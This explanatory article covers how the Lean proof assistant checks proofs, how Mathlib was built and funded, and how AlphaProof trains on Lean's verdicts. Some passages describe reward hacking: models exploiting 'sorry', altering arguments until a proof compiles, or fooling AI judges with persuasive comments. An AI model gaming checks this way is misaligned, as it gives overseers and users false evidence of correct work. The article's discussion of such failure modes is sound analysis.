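# Lean, Mathlib and the making of a machine-checkable reward for mathematics

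## What a proof assistant checks, and how the check becomes a training reward

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. It checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Examples include Isabelle, Mizar, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which is the most popular with mathematicians. Lean is also a programming language, and the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalization, and for decades it was slow work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines.

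That labour gave mathematicians certainty. AI laboratories also use Lean to train learning systems. Because Lean can decide without human help whether a proof is right, it can mark millions of a system's attempts, and those marks can guide the system's training. How useful the marks are depends on what Lean checks.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Most programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers or strings of text, and a compiler rejects a program that puts a value of one type where another belongs. Lean uses the same mechanism for mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression in the language) of that type. The notation `t : p` means "t is a proof of p". A false statement is a type with no terms.

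Lean's official textbook treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, and builds the rest of logic on this. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that its type matches the statement.

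A very short theorem shows the idea: if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold.

```
theorem swap_term (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything from the theorem's name up to `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions P and Q, assumes a proof `h` of "P and Q", and asks for a proof of "Q and P". The proof comes after `:=`. Since `h` is in effect a pair, `h.right` is a proof of Q and `h.left` is a proof of P. The function `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of the two joined by "and", in the order given. Here the result has type `Q ∧ P`, as the statement requires. If the arguments were swapped, the result would have type `P ∧ Q`, and Lean would reject it.

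Almost nobody writes a long proof this way. The usual method is to use tactics, commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove:

```
theorem swap_tactic (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The word `by` switches to tactics, and the editor then displays the goal `Q ∧ P`. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, Q and then P, and each `exact` line closes one of them by supplying a proof. Other tactics do far more in one line. For example, `simp` searches for simplifications. Lean turns both versions into the same proof term, so the choice of style does not affect the result (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes).

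### The kernel

Lean separates finding a proof term from checking it. Any person or program may find the term. The kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++, checks only whether the finished term has the right type. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because every tactic has to produce a term for the kernel, which rejects bad terms. The kernel also rejects a language model's wrong guesses. Freer and Subramanian compare this arrangement with cryptography, where a small verifier checks a certificate from an untrusted prover.

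Every theorem in Mathlib, the human-reviewed community library of mathematics in Lean, must also pass the kernel before anyone can build on it. The kernel can check that a definition is well formed, but not that it captures the notion mathematicians have in mind.

The check is also quick. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench for proof checkers, put the cost of re-checking the whole of Mathlib at about 34 minutes of processor time for the official kernel in November 2026. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems, so that is roughly 7 milliseconds for each. The fastest independent checker, a program in Rust, needed 63 seconds for the lot. (Running the tactics that generate the terms in the first place takes longer.)

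### "Sorry" and the axioms

Long proofs are written in pieces, and Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for the pieces still missing. It closes any goal, including a false one such as 2 = 3. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2 and calls it both a universal proof and a lie.

Lean implements `sorry` with an axiom. An axiom in Lean is a term whose existence the author postulates, and nothing stops the author from postulating something absurd. Lean's textbook postulates a proof of `False` in one line and derives 1 = 0 from it in the next. A reader can catch this with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems it cites. The blue check marks in the editor don't give the same assurance, since they appear even when a cited lemma contains a `sorry`.

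A clean theorem depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other count as equal, so that either can stand in for the other.
- Quotient soundness: when a mathematician builds new objects by lumping equivalent old ones together, the equivalent ones become equal. One can build the integers out of pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b. The pairs (5, 3) and (4, 2) then become the same integer.
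- Choice: from any non-empty type one may take an element without specifying which. This lets a proof establish that something exists without exhibiting it, as ordinary mathematics often does.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof that uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions in the code. This is a strong guarantee, but it is narrower than the claim on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

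The largest gap is between the formal statement and what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, and only a proof of it would fail. Somebody would notice this error because it makes the theorem false, but an error that makes a theorem easier is worse, because Lean then accepts the proof.

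Library conventions can mislead in a similar way. Mathlib assigns the derivative the value 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so a familiar rule for differentiating powers holds in Mathlib without conditions. Freer and Subramanian describe using such a theorem outside its proper range as formally valid but mathematically misleading. They advise having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone puts effort into a proof.

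An accepted proof also doesn't show that the paper it came from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, stress that an AI system asked to translate a written proof into Lean may change the argument until something compiles. The theorem is then proved even if the written proof is wrong.

There is stronger reason to trust the rules themselves. Lean's type theory was already known to be consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines this result for statements of second-order arithmetic, which concern natural numbers and sets of them. It shows that such a statement is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in the extended set theory.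 A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore takes no extra risk by trusting Lean's rules, at least for statements of this kind.

But the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends a tool called Comparator for submissions from untrusted sources. Someone writes the formal statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, re-checks it outside the sandbox with one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. According to the guide, a user must still trust the logic, Comparator's code, the sandbox and the formal statement, and assume that the checkers don't all share a bug.

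### From a check to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, raising the probability of whatever earned a reward. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes without human judgement. Here, the model receives a formal statement and usually generates several candidate proofs. Lean checks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like those that passed more likely.

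In symbols, for a problem x the training seeks parameters θ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,], \qquad r(x,y) \in \{0,1\},$$

where π_θ is the model, y is an attempt sampled from it, and r is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if not. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives this objective with one more term, a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against others at the same problem. Suppose two proofs out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two that passed stand above the average and gain probability, while the six others lose some. Not every system uses a plain 0 or 1: Google DeepMind's AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

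AlphaProof's training involved attempts at millions of statements, more than any panel of mathematicians could grade. Human ratings, which developers long used to train chatbots, were therefore impractical as a reward.

A simpler substitute is to compare the model's final answer with a known one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a program extracts the answer from a marked box in the output and awards 1 if it matches. This works for problems like "find the value of x", but it gives full marks to a lucky guess or to two errors that cancel. It also requires that somebody already know the answer, and a task that asks for a proof has no final answer to compare. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, that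 the systems used to compare a model's reasoning with reference proofs are themselves not fully trustworthy. Lean can check a proof against the statement alone, without an answer key or a reference proof, so a model can train on problems that no one has solved.

Another language model could act as the judge. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tested how well this works by pairing 250 correct Lean proofs with faulty counterparts. Some of the faulty proofs used the wrong hypothesis, some included persuasive comments defending a flawed step, and some contained Python code instead of Lean. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct proof in 59.8% of pairs when it had to give the same verdict with the two proofs in either order. Random guessing would score 25% on this test. When it scored the proofs one at a time, it ranked the correct one higher in 70.1% of pairs. Models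 built to write Lean proofs did far worse, with none above 24.4% on the two-order test. Stronger general models released since would probably do better, but training on a judge's approval would still reward any faulty proof that fooled the judge.

Ulusan and colleagues also describe a drawback of this exactness. A proof that fails at its last step earns the same zero as nonsense. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. However, Lean also returns error messages that identify what went wrong. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to read these messages and revise their proofs. The gains on a standard set of competition problems were modest, 3.2% for one starting model and 2.0% for another, with 128 tries allowed per problem.

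The accuracy of such a reward depends on the whole checking setup, of which the kernel is only one part. Training reinforces anything that passes, including a `sorry` if the developers forget to screen for it. Ulusan and colleagues therefore go too far when they call these rewards "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, the practice of scoring well without doing the task. Lean's guide to validating proofs classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attacks, because, as Freer and Subramanian explain, a language model may hit on workarounds that compile even if it has no aim to deceive.

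### Five parts of a formal reward

A laboratory that wants to train a model on Lean's verdicts needs more than Lean. It needs five things:

1. Agreed rules, so that there is a fact about whether a proof is correct.
2. A fast checker that applies those rules exactly.
3. A library of definitions and proved theorems. Without one, a user cannot even state most modern theorems, let alone prove them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean.
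4. A supply of formal problems, large and varied enough for a model to improve by practising on them.
5. Translation from ordinary mathematical language into code, because mathematicians have written nearly all their problems and proofs in prose.

The parts differ greatly in age. Bertrand Russell found his paradox about sets in 1901, and within the decade mathematicians had two repairs, Zermelo's axioms for set theory and Russell's own theory of types. Lean descends from the theory of types, and a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between the two traditions. AI translation of whole proofs became practical in 2026, by Hales's account. Which of the five parts did mathematics already have when the laboratories arrived, which did people have to build, and what did it take to build them?

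## Mathlib: building the library of checked mathematics

Mathematicians had agreed on rules of proof for about a century before Lean existed. They had also had machine checkers for almost half a century, since the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn created Automath in 1968. But no library held the definitions and theorems of modern mathematics in a checkable form that a working mathematician could use. Mathlib now comes close to being such a library, and volunteers and academics built most of it in nine years.

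### From a Microsoft project to a mathematicians' library

De Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research with software rather than mathematicians in mind. He wanted a way to prove that code, such as that inside Windows or Excel, does exactly what its designers intend, according to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, an article on Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean. He made the first commit in July 2013 and released version 0.1 in June 2014, according to the *About* page of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that now develops Lean. Hales credits de Moura with persuading Microsoft to make the code open source.

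Hardly anyone used Lean at first. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University ran a seminar on it in 2015 and took on a visiting master's student, Sebastian Ullrich. For several years Ullrich was the only person besides de Moura who added code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

In the summer of 2017 the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge held a programme called Big Proof, about bringing proof software into ordinary mathematical practice. Participants decided to move most of Lean's mathematics out of the core system and into a separate library. Mario Carneiro, a graduate student of Avigad's, and Johannes Hölzl led the new project, which started with about 15,000 lines. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, writes in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that the library then contained groups, rings, topological spaces, filters (a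 tool for defining limits), the rational numbers and little else.

Buzzard followed some of the Big Proof talks online and then adopted Lean, hoping to draw students into formalization. He complained that earlier projects, even the most impressive, dealt with simple objects such as finite groups or with nineteenth-century mathematics. Paulson (2023), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, gives this account in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* and says that the criticism helped push his own team towards harder material.

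Buzzard then turned to modern mathematics, working with Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot to write the definition of a perfectoid space in Lean. Peter Scholze had won a Fields Medal in 2018 partly for introducing these spaces. The definition alone took months and thousands of lines because it rests on a great deal of algebra and topology.

In December 2020 Scholze challenged others to formalize a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof. Commelin led the project, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. His team formalized the main technical step within half a year and the whole theorem by July 2022, and found that the proof needed only minor corrections. According to de Moura's *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science* (2026), the team checked and simplified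 the argument without fully understanding it. Paulson considers the project the best demonstration so far that formalization has real value for professional mathematicians.

By Buzzard's account, each success brought more mathematicians into the project's chat room. They started further projects, and those projects added material to Mathlib.

The community then had to move the whole library to Lean 4, which de Moura and Ullrich had been writing since 2018. Lean 4 was in practice a different language from Lean 3, and no old file worked in it. Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and volunteers repaired the rest by hand, at about a dozen files a day for ten months. By July 2023 they had ported around a million lines. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025) reports that the port left more than 5,000 notes in the code marking places where a faithful translation had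 failed. About 1,500 of them remained two years later.

Some counts of Mathlib's lines include blank lines and comments, and others don't. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that the library had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025. Buzzard replied that over 300,000 of them were blank. Another user ran a line counter and found 1.25 million lines of code, the rest being blank lines and comments. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2019) reported 140,000 lines, which should be compared with the smaller count. On that basis, Mathlib grew ninefold in six years. The table also draws on the year-end review in the Lean community's *2021* and on a talk by one of the maintainers, Brasca (2022), in *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*.

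| Date | Lines of code | All lines | Theorems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | 15,000 | – | – | The mathlib Community |
| December 2019 | 140,000 | – | – | The mathlib Community |
| December 2020 | 284,000 | 455,000 | 44,000 | Lean community |
| December 2021 | 474,000 | 745,000 | 73,000 | Lean community |
| September 2022 | – | – | 99,000 | Brasca |
| Autumn 2025 | 1,254,000 | 2,000,000 | – | Van Doorn |
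| May 2026 | – | 2,200,000 | 270,000 | De Moura |
| October 2026 | – | 2,500,000 | nearly 300,000 | Hales |

### One connected library

Mathlib is a single library whose parts have to be compatible with each other. Rothgang (2026) explains in *Introduction to Mathlib* that this is because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other.

Compatibility takes more work in Lean than on paper. The plane, for example, is the product of two lines, and one can derive its open sets either from those of the lines or from a distance defined on the plane. Mathematicians know that both methods give the same open sets and rarely mention it. In Lean, two constructions that are only provably equal are not automatically interchangeable, so a theorem about one may fail to apply to the other until someone supplies a proof that they agree.

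The mathlib Community solved this by storing the open sets inside the definition of a metric space, together with a proof that they match the distance. The product of two metric spaces then takes its open sets directly from the two factors. Both ways of getting the product's open sets therefore give the same object by definition, and users of the library don't have to think about it.

Similar decisions appear throughout the library. If someone declares the real numbers to be a metric space, Lean infers that they are also a topological space, and every theorem about topological spaces then applies to them. Lean does this by searching a network of declared connections. In late 2019 the network had 4,256 connections among 386 kinds of structure. By May 2026, de Moura had counted more than 20,000 connections and 1,500 kinds.

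Contributors also try to state each definition as generally as they can. Rothgang says that Mathlib's definition of a manifold is more general than any textbook's. Mathlib also has no separate definition of a vector space, which is a collection of things that one can add together and multiply by numbers from a field, such as the real numbers. Users write `Module K V` instead. A module is more general because it allows multiplication by elements of any ring, including the integers. Every commutative group is a module over the integers, so a lemma proved for modules applies to both vector spaces and commutative groups. But newcomers often can't find a familiar idea under its familiar name.

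Mathlib helps people formalize new results faster. In 2019 Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem about Boolean functions. Members of the Lean community formalized the proof within days, in fewer than 450 lines. They could reuse linear algebra that another team had written to formalize the solution of the cap set problem in combinatorics.

A library this connected is also fragile, since a change to one definition can break proofs in distant files. Mathlib therefore uses continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds the library with each proposed change and a bot merges the change only if everything compiles and passes the tests. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months but triggers a warning that gives the new name.

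Programs called linters catch problems in code that the kernel accepts. Baanen and colleagues count 26 in Mathlib that inspect code as people write it, with more in the packages Mathlib relies on. One flags any assumption that a proof never uses, which sometimes reveals that the theorem holds more generally than its author realized. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers. Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a statement with a subtraction may not mean what its author thinks.

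Keeping Mathlib fast also takes constant work. As the network of structures grows, Lean has more to search, and failed searches are the slowest because Lean has to try every possibility before stopping. One reorganization by Anne Baanen reduced the computation needed to build Mathlib by 19%.

### Review, and why it is slow

A maintainer must approve every change before it enters Mathlib. The kernel checks every proof, but reviewers still have to judge whether a definition is the right one, whether the library already contains the result under another name, and whether a slightly different statement would be more useful.

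The division of labour makes it easier to accept work from strangers. A reviewer doesn't need to search a newcomer's proof for mistakes, and a newcomer can propose a change without fear of breaking someone else's theorem. Rothgang cites the project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series. The project had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or mathematicians from other fields.

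According to Rothgang, Mathlib had 770 contributors in August 2026 but only 60 reviewers, including 28 maintainers, who can accept contributions. Many have teaching and supervision duties and work on Mathlib on the side. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open proposals in 2025, when there were around 30 maintainers, or about 50 proposals per maintainer, though some were waiting for their authors rather than for a reviewer. Reviewers who are not maintainers had already approved about a third of the proposals that maintainers accepted.

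Proposals were also arriving faster. In a discussion that Yin (2024) started, Rothgang calculated that Mathlib had received as many proposals in the last 18 months as it previously had in three years. Brasca replied that much of the increase was maintenance, such as splitting files, and doubted that the mathematics itself was growing faster.

AI has made the queue harder to manage. Rothgang describes people who submit proposals that a language model wrote and that they don't understand, and people who use a model to answer a reviewer's questions. He says that some of them mean well, but that they risk burning out the reviewers. Contributors must now disclose AI use and may not let a model write their comments. Rothgang thinks AI-generated code is not yet good enough for Mathlib. He refers people who just want a large open library to Tau Ceti, which is written by AI agents.

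### The cost in human effort

The Kepler conjecture shows how much work formalization by hand used to take. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved the conjecture in 1998, but the full proof did not appear in print until 2006. Hales announced plans for a formal version in January 2003. Most of the work began in 2008 with money from the US National Science Foundation, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), and the team finished in 2014. They used two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The formalization took twenty work-years and ran to 500,000 lines, or 25,000 lines per work-year, even though the team could build on HOL Light's existing library.

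For a general library, Freek Wiedijk of the University of Nijmegen made an estimate in the early 2000s. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, reasoned that mathematicians would start to formalize routinely once a library held what they all take for granted, roughly an undergraduate degree. He counted 12 subjects, each with a 400-page textbook at 3 kilobytes a page. Formal text had turned out about four times as long as the original, and a megabyte of it took about 2.5 work-years to write:

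$$12 \times 400 \times 3 \times 4 \times \frac{2.5}{1024} \approx 140 \text{ work-years}$$

Hales's rule of thumb from 2008, one week of labour for each textbook page, gives a similar estimate. The 4,800 pages would take 4,800 weeks, or 100 years at 48 working weeks a year.

Applying the same rates to Mathlib gives a rough estimate of 100 to 250 work-years, equivalent to 11 to 28 people working full time since 2017. The low figure applies the Kepler project's pace to Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. The high figure uses Wiedijk's rate of 2.5 work-years per megabyte and assumes an average of 40 characters per line, which makes Mathlib about 100 megabytes. The true figure could be higher, because these rates don't fully cover the reviewing, the rewriting and the port to Lean 4, or lower, because recent contributors have had help from AI. At an assumed $100,000 per work-year, the labour would have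 cost $10 million to $25 million.

Wiedijk concluded that no individual or small group could build the library alone. He also thought the library mattered much more than the software, because people can move a good library to a better system, and a good system is useless without a library. Mathlib's port to Lean 4 confirmed that such a move is possible.

### Who paid

For most of its first decade, Lean had no large donor. Microsoft employed de Moura, universities employed many of the mathematicians, and others worked in their free time. By the end of 2021, Mathlib already had 38% of the code it would have in autumn 2025.

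In September 2021, the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson made the first big gift, giving Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics led by Avigad. A week later, according to the Simons Foundation, the nonprofit incubator Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into a nonprofit.

They founded Lean FRO in July 2023, with $5 million from Simons Foundation International and further support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean had until then been a research project whose users had begun to expect a finished product. A focused research organization (FRO) is something between a start-up and a university laboratory, and donors fund it for a fixed term. Lean FRO's term is five years, after which a permanent foundation is to take over Lean. Lean FRO hired 11 people in its first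 year and had 20 engineers by May 2026.

In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between Lean FRO and Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Mathlib's half paid for the Mathlib Initiative, which began work that September to make the library's upkeep more professional. One of its targets is to answer 90% of review rounds within a week. The maintainers still make the technical decisions.

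Companies that depend on Lean began to contribute in 2026. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI system Aristotle uses Lean to verify its answers, announced a $300,000 gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July Amazon, where de Moura now works, made what it called the largest donation in Lean FRO's history, which would make it larger than the $5 million gifts from Gerko and Simons Foundation International. Amazon uses Lean to verify some of its software. Amazon executives Byron Cook and Shawn Bice argued that customers and regulators can more easily trust a proof if they can inspect the tools behind it, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

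These gifts total more than $40 million, all since September 2021. That is probably more than the labour in Mathlib would have cost, though much of the money goes to the Lean software and Hoskinson's centre rather than the library.

Other programmes fund the use of AI in mathematics more broadly. XTX Markets put $9.2 million into a new AI for Math Fund in December 2024. Its goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians, as Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported. The fund announced $18 million in grants the following September, and Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX later added another $13 million. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme called expMath with a similar aim.

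### Larger libraries that came second

It would be natural to suppose that AI laboratories chose Lean because it had the biggest library. It did not. The mathlib Community compared the main libraries in 2019, and Baanen and colleagues did so again in 2025:

| Library | Proof assistant | Million lines, 2019 | Million lines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Isabelle | 2.3 | 4.8 |
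| Mizar Mathematical Library | Mizar | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Mathlib | Lean | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| Mathematical Components | Rocq | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Line counts are a crude measure, because some systems require users to write out more detail than others, and the counts may treat comments differently. About half the articles in Isabelle's archive concern the verification of algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues suggest that Mizar's library may contain more mathematics. Even so, Mathlib was well behind both. Isabelle's archive grew by 2.5 million lines between the two comparisons and Mathlib by fewer than 1.8 million, although Mathlib grew far faster in proportion to its size.

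Mathlib differed more clearly in how people organized it. Buzzard (2020) cited an older complaint by Wiedijk that libraries of formal mathematics either had many contributors or were well organized, but not both. Wiedijk put Mizar's library and Isabelle's archive in the first group and HOL Light's in the second. He considered combining the two an unsolved sociological puzzle. Mathlib's maintainers have gone a long way towards solving it, but contributions have to wait in a queue for mandatory review. Such review can't fully explain their progress, since Mizar introduced it in 2006.

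Another candidate is the logic itself. Isabelle's main system uses simple types, which cannot depend on a number. For example, it has no type "integers modulo m" for a variable m, so users work with sets instead. Lean's dependent types allow this. Buzzard argued that simple types were inadequate for defining schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, but Paulson's team defined them in Isabelle and found it straightforward. Paulson points out that dependent types also cause problems. Even if i and j are equal, Lean does not automatically treat the types T(i) and T(j) as the same, and he notes that Lean users had to discard their first definition of schemes for this reason. Rocq is further evidence that the logic was not the deciding factor. Its type theory is very similar to Lean's, and people had used it to formalize two famous results, the four colour theorem and the odd order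 theorem, before Mathlib existed.

Rocq's main mathematical library avoids, on principle, the axiom of choice and the rule that every statement is either true or false. Most mathematicians use both freely, and so does Mathlib. The mathlib Community lists Mathlib's use of them among the things that attracted its users, along with the documentation and a chat room where beginners could get help. Many of those users were pure mathematicians, and they formalized the mathematics they cared about.

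### Why the AI laboratories came

AI researchers first worked with proof systems other than Lean. Google's HOList, in 2019, used HOL Light, and OpenAI's GPT-f, in 2020, used Metamath, which has a very simple logic. Members of Paulson's group at Cambridge trained language models to write Isabelle proofs. By 2025, the citation for a major programming-languages award called Lean "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". De Moura notes that every AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs, beginning with AlphaProof, used Lean.

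The contents of Mathlib explain only part of this. Olympiad problems involve school algebra, number theory and geometry rather than advanced topics such as perfectoid spaces, so an older library could probably have supplied most of the background. It seems more likely that the laboratories chose Lean because active mathematicians were using it and could write formal problems, notice faulty ones and tell whether a result was interesting. Users can also write their own tactics and tools in Lean itself, which makes it convenient to connect to a learning system. From 2023, Lean also had paid staff who wanted AI companies as users. Lean FRO's review of its first year describes a "partner-first" approach to AI, including technical support for Harmonic and help with training open models on Lean data.

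After that, each laboratory that adopted Lean gave others more reason to use it. They could compare their results with its results and train on any Lean proofs it published.

The people who built Mathlib mostly did not build it for AI, and for about its first six years its usefulness as part of a training signal was a by-product. De Moura wanted correct software, while Buzzard wanted modern mathematics and students who could formalize it. The mathlib Community wrote in 2019 that the project had no end goal and would follow the wishes of its contributors.

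Supporting AI has since become one of the purposes. Gerko's gift was explicitly meant to advance AI in mathematics, and the Mathlib Initiative lists training datasets among its aims. Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 requires error messages and documentation to work as well for AI agents as for people. It also puts off work on a debugger, which programmers often request, because agents are already good at finding bugs.

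The library still limits what a model can attempt. Buzzard (2026) observed in February that AI was solving problems of Paul Erdős in Lean but could not do the same for the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. The Erdős problems mostly use elementary notions, whereas the Langlands problems could not yet be stated in Lean because Mathlib lacked the definitions. In May 2026, de Moura estimated that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics.

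## AlphaProof: training a prover on Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof is a system from Google DeepMind that searches for proofs in Lean and learns from the ones it finds. In July 2024 it contributed most of the first AI entry to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Two years later, AI models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu surpassed that result with full marks at the same competition, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

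Hubert and colleagues published an itemized account of the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The DeepMind team got the rules, the checker and most of the library from Lean and Mathlib. They had to build the supply of formal problems and the translator that produced them, which took more computing than training the system to prove theorems.

AlphaProof follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves, a search tries them out, and the results train the network to suggest better ones. AlphaProof does the same with Lean in place of the board and tactics in place of moves. AlphaZero could generate all its practice by playing against itself because every game of Go starts from the same empty board. But in mathematics, each statement is a new starting position that somebody has to supply.

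### Lean as a game

The state of the game is the current hypotheses and open goals, which a Lean user sees in the editor partway through a proof. The network receives the state as text. A move is a tactic, also written as text. Lean runs it and returns either an error or a new state. The attempt ends when the proof is complete or the computing budget runs out.

Each tactic has a reward of −1. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so if a proof needs six more tactics, the return is −6.

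Proofs often branch into subgoals, and AlphaProof then uses the minimum of the subgoals' returns rather than their sum. Suppose a tactic splits the goal into two subgoals, one of which takes 3 more tactics and the other 5. The minimum is −5, the return of the longer branch, whereas the sum would be −8. Counting the splitting tactic, the return is −6. A split into two subgoals of 4 tactics each would return −5, even though both proofs contain nine tactics. The rule therefore favours splits into subgoals of similar difficulty.

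Lean was not built for this kind of use, so the team had to modify it. They compiled the tactics that AlphaProof used most to C, which made some of them six times faster. They limited the running time of each tactic and the size of numbers, so that a single bad tactic could not stall a machine. They also wrote about 100 elementary theorems, along with some definitions and tactics, that Mathlib lacked. Many of these are now in Mathlib.

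While the search works on one subgoal, the software closes the others with a private version of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A finished proof that still contained one would be invalid, so the team ran every proof through the ordinary Lean program again, in a file with the full statement, and checked that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### The network and the search

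The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads the state and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a set of tactics to try, six at a time. The value estimates the return, meaning how many steps remain.

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, from which it had removed all Lean code. It then trained the network to imitate the human proofs in Mathlib, split into roughly 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a human used there. This second stage taught the network to use Lean's syntax and gave it an initial estimate of how long proofs tend to be.

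The search builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are tactics. Each pass starts at the original statement and follows branches down to an unexplored state. There the network proposes six tactics, Lean discards those that fail, and the search merges any that lead to the same state. The search then uses the network's estimate for the newly explored state to update the estimates for all the states above it.

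To choose a branch, the search picks the tactic *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}.$$

The first term rewards tactics that seem to lead to a short proof. *V* is minus the estimated number of steps, and Hubert and colleagues give γ as 0.99 in the supplement to their paper. A tactic that finishes the proof therefore has *Q* = 1, one that starts a 10-step proof has *Q* ≈ 0.91, and one that starts a 50-step proof has *Q* ≈ 0.61.

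The second term favours tactics that the search has tried less often. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, and the sum is the total for all tactics in that state. The factor *c*(*s*) is about 0.002 on the first visit and rises to about 0.7 after 3,200 visits. The search therefore starts with the tactic that looks best and tries more alternatives if that tactic keeps failing.

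The policy π also appears in the formula, but with τ set to 200 it has little effect there. A tactic with a probability of 50% under π gets a factor of 0.997, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.977. The policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree. If the search keeps returning to a state, the network proposes more tactics for it.

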